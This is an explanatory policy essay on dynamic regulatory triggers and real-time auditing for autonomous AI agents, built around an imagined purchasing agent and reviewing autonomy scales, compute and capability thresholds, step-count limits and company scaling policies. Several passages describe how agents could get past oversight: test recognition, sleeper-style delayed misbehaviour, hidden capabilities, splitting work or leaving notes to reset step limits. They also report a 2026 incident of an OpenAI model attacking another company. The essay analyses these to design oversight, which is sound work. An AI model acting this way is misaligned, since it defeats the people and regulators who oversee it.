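# Dynamic regulatory triggers and real-time auditing for highly autonomous AI

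## What are regulatory triggers and real-time audits?

A dynamic regulatory trigger is a rule that changes what a company must do about an AI system once a measured condition reaches a set value. A real-time audit checks the system's actions against set requirements while it is operating or within minutes. Someone independent of the company running the system does the check. Researchers have proposed both, under various names, for governing AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using software tools and acting on other systems. Product regulation mostly applies before sale, through testing and approval, and after harm, through fines and lawsuits. Triggers and real-time audits are meant to cover the time in between, while the agent is operating.

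No country has a complete system of this kind, and neither term has a settled legal definition.

A purchasing agent makes the idea concrete. Suppose a mid-sized manufacturer gives an AI agent the job of keeping its warehouse stocked with spare parts at the lowest cost. The agent reads stock levels, compares suppliers, writes to them, places orders and pays the invoices from a company account. (The company is imaginary, and so are all the figures attached to it.)

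### The four parts of a trigger

A complete trigger consists of a measurement, a threshold, a consequence and an authority. For the purchasing agent, the measurement could be the total that the agent pays out in any 24 hours without a person's approval, and the threshold could be €50,000. The consequence could be that a member of staff must then approve every payment and the manufacturer must send the agent's logs to the regulator within a day. The regulator, as the authority, confirms that spending exceeded the threshold, enforces the consequence and lifts it once it knows why spending jumped. Without an authority, the manufacturer could decide for itself that the jump was harmless.

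A fixed rule, by contrast, imposes the same duty regardless of events. It might require a person to approve every payment the agent makes, which is safe but removes much of the reason for having the agent. A scheduled review does respond to events, but only on set dates. If inspectors come each January and a February software update changes how the agent picks suppliers, eleven months pass before anyone outside the company reviews the change.

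*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) proposes that AI systems that companies use internally be assessed after certain events as well as on set dates. Possible triggers include test results that show sophisticated deception or operation beyond specified bounds, a move into a new high-stakes use, and a pattern of worrying behaviour in incident reports. The case for event-based triggers is especially strong for internal systems, because they can change without a public release, which is the natural time for a check.

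Triggers can also loosen duties. In *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth*, Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2024) propose "dynamic certification" for robots, drones and other AI-equipped machines. A regulator might first allow a drone to fly only in rural areas by day, then extend the permission to night flights or towns as evidence of safe performance builds up, and withdraw it if performance gets worse. Medicine regulators do something similar when they approve a drug for a narrow use and widen the approval later. Under this scheme, the purchasing agent might start with orders under €200 from three known suppliers. Bakirtzis and colleagues illustrate the scheme with an imagined delivery robot rather than a trial, and they acknowledge that it would need robust performance metrics and clear thresholds for each expansion or restriction of permission.

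Most AI-specific thresholds have used a much cruder measurement. As of January 2025, they relied primarily on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). That number hardly changes once training ends, so regulators can use it to decide which models deserve attention, but not to track what an agent built on one of them is doing. The report also points out that any threshold imposes a cutoff on risks that mostly vary continuously. For example, a €50,000 daily spending threshold would separate a purchasing agent that spends €49,900 from one that spends €50,100, though the first is hardly safer.

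### Auditing while the system runs

Two things separate a real-time audit from its neighbours: who does the checking, and when.

| Kind of check | Who does it | When | For the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Usually the operator | Continuously | The finance team watches a live list of orders and payments |
| Periodic audit | An independent assessor | Every quarter or year, after the event | An auditor traces 200 of last year's payments back to their invoices |
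| Real-time audit | An independent assessor | During operation or within minutes | An outside auditor's software examines each payment before the bank releases it |

One check in such an audit might compare the bank account on each payment with the account listed for that supplier in a register that the agent cannot edit. If the two differ, the system holds the payment and alerts a human auditor. If a fraudster posing as a supplier sends the agent new bank details, the agent may believe the message, but no money is sent until someone has reviewed the payment. The check tests a single action against a single requirement, whereas a trigger changes the company's duties from then on. The two can also be linked. For example, five mismatched accounts in a week would be a sensible measurement for another trigger.

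Accountants had this idea decades ago. *Continuous Process Audit System* (1989), a paper from Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, described a way to audit large database systems continuously, which was first applied to AT&T's billing data. The current professional guidance is *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring*, which the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, revised in 2025. It explains that internal auditors typically test a company's controls in cycles, using a sample of transactions that may have taken place months earlier. Continuous auditing uses software to evaluate larger samples on an ongoing basis.

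Under the IIA's strict division of roles, operational managers own the risks, compliance and risk departments oversee them, and internal auditors provide independent assurance about both. Managers and compliance staff do the continuous monitoring, and auditors do the continuous auditing. Auditors can test management's monitoring as well as the transactions themselves, and they can audit continuously even if management monitors nothing.

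Not all of this carries over to AI agents. Internal auditors are independent of the managers they check but work for the same organisation, so they are less independent than an outside assessor. "Continuous" in accounting can mean daily or even monthly, which is reasonable for a ledger, where somebody can correct a wrong entry, but too slow for an agent that can send money abroad in seconds. Accounting software compares records with known norms, which works well for checking a bank account number but much less well for judging whether an agent had a sound reason to drop one supplier for another.

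### What makes a system highly autonomous

A system's autonomy depends largely on who sets the goal, who chooses the means, and who approves the actions. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), by a law professor at Queen Mary University of London and five student researchers, distinguishes "goal autonomy", which stays with the human user, from "solution autonomy", which the user hands to the agent. For example, a manufacturer sets the goal of keeping its warehouse full at low cost. The agent works out how to do this, may recruit other AI systems to help, and acts directly on the outside world, for instance by making payments.

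Approval is a matter of degree. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement, and they grade it by the role that remains for the user:

- Level 1, operator. A buyer in the purchasing department runs the process and asks the agent for help, say with a price comparison.
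- Level 2, collaborator. Buyer and agent divide the tasks, and the buyer can take over the agent's share at any time.
- Level 3, consultant. The agent plans and acts, and asks the buyer for preferences and direction along the way.
- Level 4, approver. The agent comes back only when it cannot proceed alone, needs a password or wants a signature for a consequential action.
- Level 5, observer. The buyer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

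"Highly autonomous" fits levels 4 and 5. The €50,000 trigger effectively forces the agent from level 5 to level 4, because above the threshold every payment needs an approver.

On this definition, autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A simple program that runs calculations in the background all day, unsupervised, has more autonomy than a very capable agent that must ask before each step. A regulator who watched only capability scores would therefore not notice if a manufacturer removed an agent's approval step. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, and that these be renewed whenever the agent's tools or surroundings change. They also acknowledge that approval at level 4 can become rubber-stamping. If a user approves actions without checking them, the risks are much the same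 as with a level 5 agent, which acts alone.

Systems at these levels are already on the market. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) applied the scale to 30 deployed agents. Chat assistants were at levels 1 to 3. Browser agents, which operate websites for the user, were at levels 4 and 5 and offered few chances to intervene midway through a task. Some business agents ran at levels 3 to 5 once deployed, with events such as a new email triggering them to start work without human involvement. Developers documented a way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Twelve agents offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a usage limit.

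Other scales define the levels of autonomy differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects several, including one that reserves the word "agent" for fully autonomous AI, although most products sold as agents are not fully autonomous. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability, also has five levels but adds the range of an agent's functions and its access to outside tools. The names of the parties vary too. In the EU's AI Act, the "deployer" is the organisation that puts a system to use, here the manufacturer, while Reed and colleagues use the word for the intermediary that adapts a model for its customers. A statute that attached duties to "highly autonomous agents" without saying how to measure autonomy would likely lead to litigation.

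### Three assumptions under strain

Reed and colleagues also make the most complete legal argument for live oversight. They examined British regulation of online platforms and financial services, data protection law, and the EU's AI Act, and argue that all of these rest on assumptions that agents undermine.

One assumption is that a firm can foresee and control the risks of what it does, including the risks of technology it buys. But in the example, a software vendor built the manufacturer's purchasing agent by adapting a general model that an AI company had trained. The AI company knows how its model tends to fail but does not know that it is now buying gearbox parts. The vendor understands purchasing but only part of the model, and the manufacturer knows little beyond its own warehouse. Commercial confidentiality keeps the firms from sharing much of this knowledge, and some risks appear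 only when the components interact. Because the agent chooses its own means, even a firm with all the documents could not list in advance everything it might do. In July 2026, the press reported a concrete example of this concern, that an OpenAI agent had hacked another platform by itself.

Regulation also assumes that people make and carry out the decisions. Lawmakers can leave a standard such as "reasonable care" vague because a judge can imagine being the purchasing manager and ask what a sensible one would have done, but nobody can imagine being the agent in that way. As a workable standard for now, Reed and colleagues propose that an AI system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation.

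The last assumption is that a firm can explain its actions afterwards. If a purchasing manager pays the wrong account, an investigator can ask why and test the answer. A language model will also produce a plausible explanation, but it may not reflect what caused the payment. The agent also won't reliably repeat the error under the same conditions, so a regulator learns little from one breach about the next.

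Reed and colleagues conclude from this that oversight has to happen while a system is operating, with live access to logs, test results and documentation, clear routes for escalation and possibly the power to suspend the system. They think only automated supervision could keep up. The inference is sound but limited, because live access shows what an agent is doing without supplying the missing reasons. It also supports real-time audits more than triggers. The case for triggers has to rest on the point about foresight. If nobody can list the risks beforehand, some duties will have to depend on what is discovered during operation.

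### The case for the law as it stands

Those who take the opposing view point out that many legal duties already attach to outcomes. Under the EU's data protection law, whoever decides why and how to process personal data is responsible for the result, even if software made the choice. After the Dutch tax authority's automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, the tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected that defence. Interface likewise holds that tort law already covers AI in principle, and that the open question is how courts will apply it. If the manufacturer is responsible for whatever its purchasing agent does, it has a strong reason to install its own checks, and it knows its warehouse better than a regulator does.

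Stable rules are easier to obey, too. The manufacturer can build its approval process around a fixed rule once, train its staff and show an inspector the paperwork. Reed and colleagues dislike this tick-box style of compliance, but they grant that a regulator can verify it without qualitative judgement. They also find that firms are reluctant to invest in safeguards when they do not know what their regulator will expect. Duties that shift with a measurement could make them more reluctant.

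Reed and colleagues observe that once a regulator publishes guidance, a firm that followed it can often expect only to have to correct the failure for the future, so an outcome duty that appears absolute becomes something like due diligence in practice. Firms that monitor closely also create evidence against themselves, which weakens their incentive to monitor. For the purchasing agent, I think timing matters more than the wording of any duty.

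Liability after the event is probably enough if an autonomous AI system orders the wrong bolts for a manufacturer, because the manufacturer can send them back. But if the system pays €400,000 to a fraudster overnight, liability settles who bears the loss and does not stop the transfer.

Whether the objection about stability holds depends on how the regulator writes the trigger. If a manufacturer knows from the first day what happens when spending reaches €50,000, the rule is stable even though the manufacturer's duties change at that point. The manufacturer can fairly object if the regulator can move the threshold at short notice, or if there is no way to know in advance how the regulator will count the spending.

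## What could set off a trigger?

The €50,000 limit on the purchasing agent is workable because the bank records every payment. Much of what regulators fear from highly autonomous AI leaves no such record, so they have to measure a proxy instead. The proxies that give the earliest warning, above all training compute, reveal little about how an agent behaves. Regulators can learn much more from incidents, but only after something has gone wrong.

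### Training compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, applies this rule to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, and gets about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This exceeds the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities.

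For years, the number of operations used to train a model was a decent guide to its capability, because the leading language models shared one basic design and differed mainly in size and data. It also indicated how much money the developer had. According to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, which the Institute for Law and AI published in January 2026, 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023, so a threshold at that level spared small firms. That protection weakens every year as computing gets cheaper.

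Training compute has also become less closely linked to capability, because newer models gain much of their ability by reasoning at length while in use. A regulator could try to count this "inference compute" as well, but Osogami sees four obstacles. First, researchers know much less about how capability grows with inference compute than with training compute. Second, several organisations can run the same agent in parallel without knowing of each other. Third, an agent can store the results of one run and reuse them in another, so it is unclear where a run begins and ends. Fourth, an agent that keeps learning can find a good plan through a long search, then retrain its language model to produce that plan in one step. From then on it uses very little inference compute, though it is as skilled as before.

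Some recent proposals use a company's total spending on AI research or computing instead. Companies would find it harder to avoid this measure by shifting work from training to inference, but it describes the company rather than any particular agent. Osogami would keep compute thresholds as one of several components, and they are still useful as a first filter because they are easy to apply.

### Scores on capability tests

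A closer look usually means testing. The best-known measure for autonomy comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50% time horizon". METR's researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and calculated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon measures ability, not how long people leave an agent unsupervised.

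Tests like this go out of date quickly. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR had to add longer ones. A forum post on the updated results, *METR Time Horizons*, put the growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. At the faster rate, a model with a 48-minute horizon would reach the eight-hour ceiling in a year. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

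A test can alert a regulator before a model is released, though not before it is trained, and it can understate what the model can do. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed the first year of its safety policy, it found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged the effect small, but a company that wanted a low score could leave out these techniques on purpose. The model itself may be another source of error. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

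### Counting unsupervised steps

Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, worries about human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes, and wants regulators to count what agents do. He proposes to judge an agent's sequence of actions alone, whatever ordinary situation it starts from. His reasoning builds on a standard way of thinking about safe machines, in which the next state of the world depends on its present state and the machine's action. An overseer who knows the present state can therefore forbid the actions that lead to a dangerous one. But an agent working on the open internet observes only a small part of the world's state, and nobody has a list of the states that precede a catastrophe, whereas an overseer can log all of the agent's actions.

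He calls a sequence "acceptable" if it carries low existential risk and "strongly acceptable" if the risk is very low. In general, a new sequence is acceptable if it is similar enough to one that experience has shown to be strongly acceptable. In its basic form, the rule uses the simplest measure of similarity, which is length. S(n) is the set of all sequences of n permitted actions. If there is sufficient evidence that every sequence in S(T − 1) is strongly acceptable, then every sequence in S(T) is acceptable, and agents may take up to T consecutive actions without human involvement.

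The two grades allow the permitted number of steps to increase one at a time. An agent may take T steps while sequences of that length are merely acceptable, but it may take T + 1 only after enough experience has made sequences of T steps strongly acceptable.

For the purchasing agent, Osogami would let a regulator ignore internal reasoning and count only actions that affect the outside world, here messages to suppliers, orders and payments. If the manufacturer has a year of records in which the agent took up to four such actions at a time, and the regulator accepts them as proof of very low risk, then T is 5. The agent may ask two suppliers for quotes, place an order, confirm the delivery date and pay the invoice. A buyer must then check its work before the agent does anything else. If three months of five-step runs go well, the limit rises to six. At one step every three months, the agent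 would need more than eleven years to get from five steps to 50. Osogami intends the rule to slow the growth of autonomy, but few manufacturers would wait that long.

The example also shows how much the word "every" covers. With ten kinds of action, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five steps and a million of six. Nobody will try them all, so the evidence covers only the sequences that agents happen to have produced. The rule depends on the assumption that one more step rarely adds much danger. Osogami grants that length is not a direct measure of risk and argues only that the number of dangerous sequences grows with length.

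One objection is that a single action can be enough to do harm. Osogami answers that developers should remove inherently dangerous actions from the agent's repertoire beforehand, leaving only actions that are individually safe in normal conditions. This works for actions like launching a missile. It works less well for "pay invoice", which is harmless at €200 but ruinous at €400,000, so that action would also need a limit on the amount. It fails for agents that can write and run their own code, because one such action can contain a whole program. Osogami accepts that an agent is not fit for deployment if its repertoire is too open-ended for anyone to vouch for each action. This standard would exclude a large share of the agents already in use.

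Agents can also get round the limit by splitting the work. Ten agents that take five steps each can accomplish what one agent would need 50 steps to do. Osogami extends the rule to cover this. The regulator would look at the "action graph", a map of how the agents' actions fed into one another, and would accept graphs of N actions once graphs of N − 1 were strongly acceptable. A central controller can count the actions, and agents without one would have to report their actions to each other. Osogami has no solution for agents that collaborate by chance. Storing results could also get round the limit, because an agent that stops at step five and leaves notes for a fresh copy has arguably started a new sequence, unless the regulator defines a sequence by its task.

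The objection that seems hardest to answer is that the evidence may mislead. Osogami himself warns that an advanced agent may recognise a test and behave well during it, or act harmlessly until a set date. Such an agent would climb the ladder with a perfect record. The rule therefore protects well against agents that make mistakes, which also show up in short runs, but only weakly against agents that deceive.

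Companies would file a list of permitted actions, a step limit with an explanation of how they count steps, and evidence that runs shorter than the limit are safe. A regulator would then decide. Osogami suggests building the limit into the agent's own objective so that it shuts itself down, but does not say how to ensure that it does. A counter in the separate software that passes on the agent's orders would be harder for the agent to tamper with. Companies would define a step themselves. Osogami expects them to choose a definition that keeps the agent useful, but for the same reason they may count five actions as one step.

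### Permissions, agency and drift

A regulator can learn a good deal about an agent before the agent runs. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, rate autonomy by reading the code that connects a language model to its tools. They score five attributes, each at one of three levels. Two attributes, the actions the agent can take and the environment it works in, concern its impact. The other three concern oversight: how the system coordinates its agents, how it involves people, and whether users can see what it is doing. On actions, an agent that can only converse scores low, one with a fixed set of tools scores in the middle, and one that can run any code scores high.

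Three raters applied the scheme to ten applications built with AutoGen, a popular framework for building agents. Eight of the ten got the highest autonomy rating for actions, and seven got it for human involvement. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the raters scored 0.64 overall but only 0.30 on actions. Developers often add their own tools or a second framework, which makes it hard to tell from the code everything an agent can do.

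Inspection gives early warning at little cost, and a regulator could require a new inspection whenever the code changes. However, it misses behaviour that emerges only in use, and a system can pass inspection without meeting the requirement in practice. In two of the applications, one sub-agent consulted a human while the sub-agents that carried out the work did not.

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, would measure the model rather than the code around it. They divide agency into three traits that they regard as separate from intelligence:

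- Preference rigidity is how firmly a system keeps to its preferences from task to task. The purchasing agent might favour one supplier whatever the order.
- Independent operation is how readily it proceeds on assumptions. The agent might guess a missing part number instead of asking for it.
- Goal persistence is how hard it tries after a setback. If the bank declined a payment, the agent might look for another way to pay.

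To measure a trait, researchers would run a model through scenarios that elicit the trait and train a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to detect it in the model's internal activity. They could also adjust the trait by changing the activity at one layer from h to h + αv, where v is the direction that corresponds to the trait and α is the strength of the adjustment. A controller would change α until the probe's reading reached a target between −1 and 1. Regulators could use this scale to set a maximum level of agency for each industry, and insurers could charge more for systems near the top of the scale.

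All of this is a hypothesis that Boddy and Joseph say needs validation across different uses and types of agent. They argue that it is harder for a deceptive model to fake its internal readings than its outputs. That is plausible, but a developer could still train a model until the probe gave the reading the developer wanted. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which the manufacturer in the example would not have.

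An agent's real authority can grow even when its code and model stay the same. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic tool to advise its doctors. As they come to trust it, they override it less and less, until the tool is in effect making the decisions. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, want organisations to track such movement along three dimensions: decision authority (who decides), process autonomy (how far the system runs without people) and accountability (who answers for the outcome). They name four crossings that should change the oversight:

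- People can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples.
- Understanding the system's inner workings is no longer enough, so overseers have to validate its results.
- The system goes from giving recommendations to making decisions.
- Several systems start to produce collective behaviour that nobody sees by watching one of them.

For the hospital, Engin and Hand suggest auditing how often doctors override the tool, how it responds to unexpected inputs, and how responsibility passes between technical and medical staff. The override rate is the most practical of these, since many organisations could calculate it from records they already keep. But a fall from 12% to 1% could mean either that doctors have stopped checking the tool's output or that the tool has improved. An auditor could tell which by planting known errors and counting how many the doctors catch. A manager could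 also keep the rate above the threshold by asking for a few token overrides each week.

Engin and Hand concede that there are no standard methods yet for placing a system on the three dimensions. They also warn that categories that shift too often create uncertainty. They would keep fixed risk classes, such as those in the EU's AI Act, as a baseline.

### Scale of use and reported incidents

Scale is easier to measure. If an agent makes one bad payment in 100,000, a firm that sends 1,000 payments a day will see an error every few months, while a platform that handles a million a day will see ten daily. Operators can count users, accounts or transactions as they happen, so a scale trigger can fire before any harm occurs. However, a company can stay under the threshold by splitting one large deployment across several subsidiaries, unless the rule adds them together.

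Incidents are the most direct evidence of danger, but they come later than other evidence. They also have to be reported by someone, and a firm that monitors less closely will find fewer of them. Near misses, such as a payment that the bank happened to block, would give earlier warning, but they are even easier to leave out of reports.

Even a public incident may not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that outside experts disagreed over the implications of a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model attacked another company. OpenAI had been treating its newest model as "High" risk for cybersecurity, the lower of its two levels. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought that escaping onto the internet through an unknown flaw and attacking a company should count as "Critical",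 the higher level, and that if it didn't, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought Critical might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives control over a computer's operating system. If experts can disagree about whether the same event crosses a threshold, it is too vague to serve as a legal trigger.

### The companies' own thresholds

High and Critical come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025. The framework covers biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's leaders recommends the type and level of safeguards.

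A forum post on that version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities, so crossing that threshold had no definite consequence. Another, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objected that OpenAI alone judges whether its models have crossed the line. The safety documentation for GPT-5.5 included outside evaluations of biological and cyber risks but none of self-improvement. For a model later than GPT-5.6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Treating "cannot rule out" as a crossing is sensible when a threshold is vague, because doubt then leads to more caution.

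Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on December 2. One of its two autonomy thresholds covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences later. Whether a system meets this threshold depends on its permissions and people's reliance on it as much as on its capability.

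The other covers AI that does AI research. Anthropic considers it met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the second, Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate seen without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

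Unlike tests of a single model, this measurement can reveal a change in how fast every later model will arrive, but it is hard to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and analysed internal data. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. With a threshold of 2, a regulator could not tell from these estimates whether Anthropic had crossed it.

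The same uncertainty lets a developer choose how to present its estimate. In August, Anthropic told the public that the acceleration was below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the document, Anthropic put its central estimate just under 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold.

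Anthropic declared on November 10, in an amendment to its share prospectus, that the threshold had been met (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based the declaration on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress. Expectation is a reasonable basis, because by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it is already over. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had acknowledged that it had recognized a past acceleration of this kind only after the fact. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen, and METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative.

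Anthropic decides for itself whether a threshold is met. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. They report their decisions to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors posing similar risks, the board and the Trust must both approve it. Once the research threshold is met, Anthropic must also obtain an outside review of any risk report with significant redactions. The reviewer can criticise the report publicly but cannot stop Anthropic from going ahead.

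Crossing the threshold triggers Anthropic's plans for better security, comprehensive logs of AI development and more alignment testing, but not an automatic pause. Anthropic says it cannot commit alone to the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. The company can also rewrite the threshold. In February 2026 it said that ruling out that an earlier version of the threshold had been crossed now required more subjective assessments than it liked, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. It may well have done so to improve the definitions, but a regulated firm should not be able to change its own trigger.

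### Waiting until compliance is cheap

A trigger can also depend on the cost of complying with a rule. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* proposes "automatability triggers," under which a legislature passes a rule now but the rule takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. The paper argues that AI systems will soon handle much of the testing, reporting and incident monitoring that safety laws require. Lawmakers who fear acting too early could therefore delay a rule's start until compliance costs less.

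The law in the sample text would ban unauthorised exports of AI models that cost more than $10 million to train and make it substantially easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Large companies can afford the human experts currently needed to assess whether a model makes this easier, but small ones may not be able to. The law would therefore take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated tool could make the assessment. The tool would have to wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models and miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones. It would also have to cost at most $10,000 per model, be available to all firms on fair terms, and produce a summary that people can check.

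An acknowledged weakness of the proposal is that the law would start too late if dangerous capabilities arrived before the compliance tools. AI also cannot make every duty cheap to comply with. Software cannot shorten a compulsory six-month wait before release, and guarding a data centre requires people on site. The accuracy test is demanding too. To show a miss rate below 1% with reasonable confidence, a tool would need to catch about 300 known dangerous models in a row, and far fewer than that exist to test it on.

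The prospect of a market may encourage software firms to build the tool, but a developer that dislikes the law has a reason to keep its own tool private. An automatability trigger is therefore best suited to paperwork and routine testing, where a late start does limited damage. For rules meant to prevent catastrophe, a fixed latest start date would remove most of the danger of waiting.

### The measurements compared

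The ratings below are judgements from the evidence above. How often a given threshold would produce false alarms is a separate matter.

| Measurement | How early it warns | How easy it is to measure | How well it resists gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very early, before training | Easy | Weak, since developers can shift work to inference |
| Capability test scores | Before release, if testing comes first | Moderate, and getting harder | Weak to moderate; developers can test half-heartedly and models may hide abilities |
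| Consecutive unsupervised steps | During operation, before long chains finish | Easy once there is a definition of a step | Weak without rules on bundling and splitting |
| Permissions, from the code | Before deployment | Moderate; raters disagree about actions | Moderate |
| Agency, from internal probes | Before deployment, in theory | Unproven | Unknown |
| Decision authority, from override rates | Gradually, during use | Easy to count, hard to interpret | Weak unless auditors plant errors |
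| Scale of use | During use, often before harm | Easy | Moderate, if the rule adds up related deployments |
| Reported incidents | Late | Moderate; severity is open to dispute | Weak where the operator does the reporting |
| Acceleration of AI research | Early for later models, late for current ones | Hard, with wide margins of error | Weak while the company holds the data |
| Cost of automated compliance | No warning of danger | Hard | Moderate; developers can withhold tools |

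## Where should a threshold be set, and how often will it be wrong?

For every trigger, someone has to choose the threshold at which it fires. A lower threshold stops more agents that were doing nothing wrong, while a higher one lets more harm through. Weather forecasters and computer security engineers have faced this trade-off for decades and developed much of the useful mathematics.

### The cost of acting and the loss it averts

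Suppose that acting costs C and averts a loss L, which would otherwise occur with probability p. Doing nothing costs pL on average, while acting costs C whatever happens. Acting is therefore cheaper when pL is greater than C, or

p > C/L

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. Each alarm costs the village $60, because six villagers leave work for an hour at $10 each. If a wolf takes three sheep worth $200 each, the village loses $600. The boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 60/600, or 10%. Even if he judges the odds perfectly, up to nine in ten of his warnings could be false. A trigger that often gives false alarms may therefore have the right threshold.

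For highly autonomous AI, the ratio can be much smaller. If suspending a fleet of agents for a day costs $2 million and would avert a loss of $1 billion, the threshold is 0.2%, or one in 500. At that probability, 500 suspensions cost $1 billion and avert one such loss, so 499 of them look pointless afterwards. If suspension worked only half the time, the threshold would double to 0.4%.

Nobody knows p or L this well. Suppose half of the regulator's experts put the probability at 0.01% and the other half at 1%. The rule uses the average, about 0.5%, so the regulator should act even though half its experts think the risk is far below the threshold. A regulator that used the midpoint in orders of magnitude, 0.1%, would not act. Uncertainty about the loss matters as much. If L could be anything from $100 million to $10 billion, the threshold could be anything from 2% down to 0.02%. Inputs this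 uncertain can't produce a precise threshold, but a regulator using the rule has to state the costs and losses it has assumed, and others can then dispute them.

The rule also minimises the average loss, which makes sense for someone who faces many similar decisions and can recover from each loss. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) shows that someone who mainly fears a very bad outcome should accept more false warnings. In the paper's example, a damaging event such as a frost has a one-in-30 chance each day, and protection costs a tenth of the damage. The forecaster should accept false warnings on 8% of harmless days to minimise the average monthly loss, but on 23% to limit the loss in an unusually bad month. By the paper's formula, the first setting catches about half of the frosts and the second about three quarters.

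Irreversible harm strengthens the case for a low threshold, because a regulator can lift a suspension but can't undo a catastrophe. A short suspension also gives the regulator time to gather evidence, so it needs less justification than a permanent ban. But if the regulator treats the loss L as infinite, any probability above zero justifies suspending every agent, even those whose absence would itself do lasting damage, as it could in a hospital.

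### When harm is rare, most alarms are false

Suppose AI agents carry out a million runs a day and ten of these are seriously harmful. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Each day it raises 9.5 true alarms on average and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

Computer security has the same problem. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system. With the numbers above, a monitor that caught every harmful run would add one true alarm every two days. For half of the alarms to be real, its developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000.

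Whether a monitor like this is worth having depends on the cost of responding to an alarm relative to the loss averted. When an alarm sounds, the probability that the run is harmful rises from 0.001% to 0.94%, so acting on every alarm pays only if C/L is below 0.94%. If a $20 review can avert a $10,000 loss, the ratio is 0.2% and the reviews are worthwhile. If each review costs $200, the ratio is 2% and the operator would do better to ignore the monitor. Staffing is also a constraint, because at ten minutes per alarm the reviews would take about 170 hours a day, or full-time work for 21 people.

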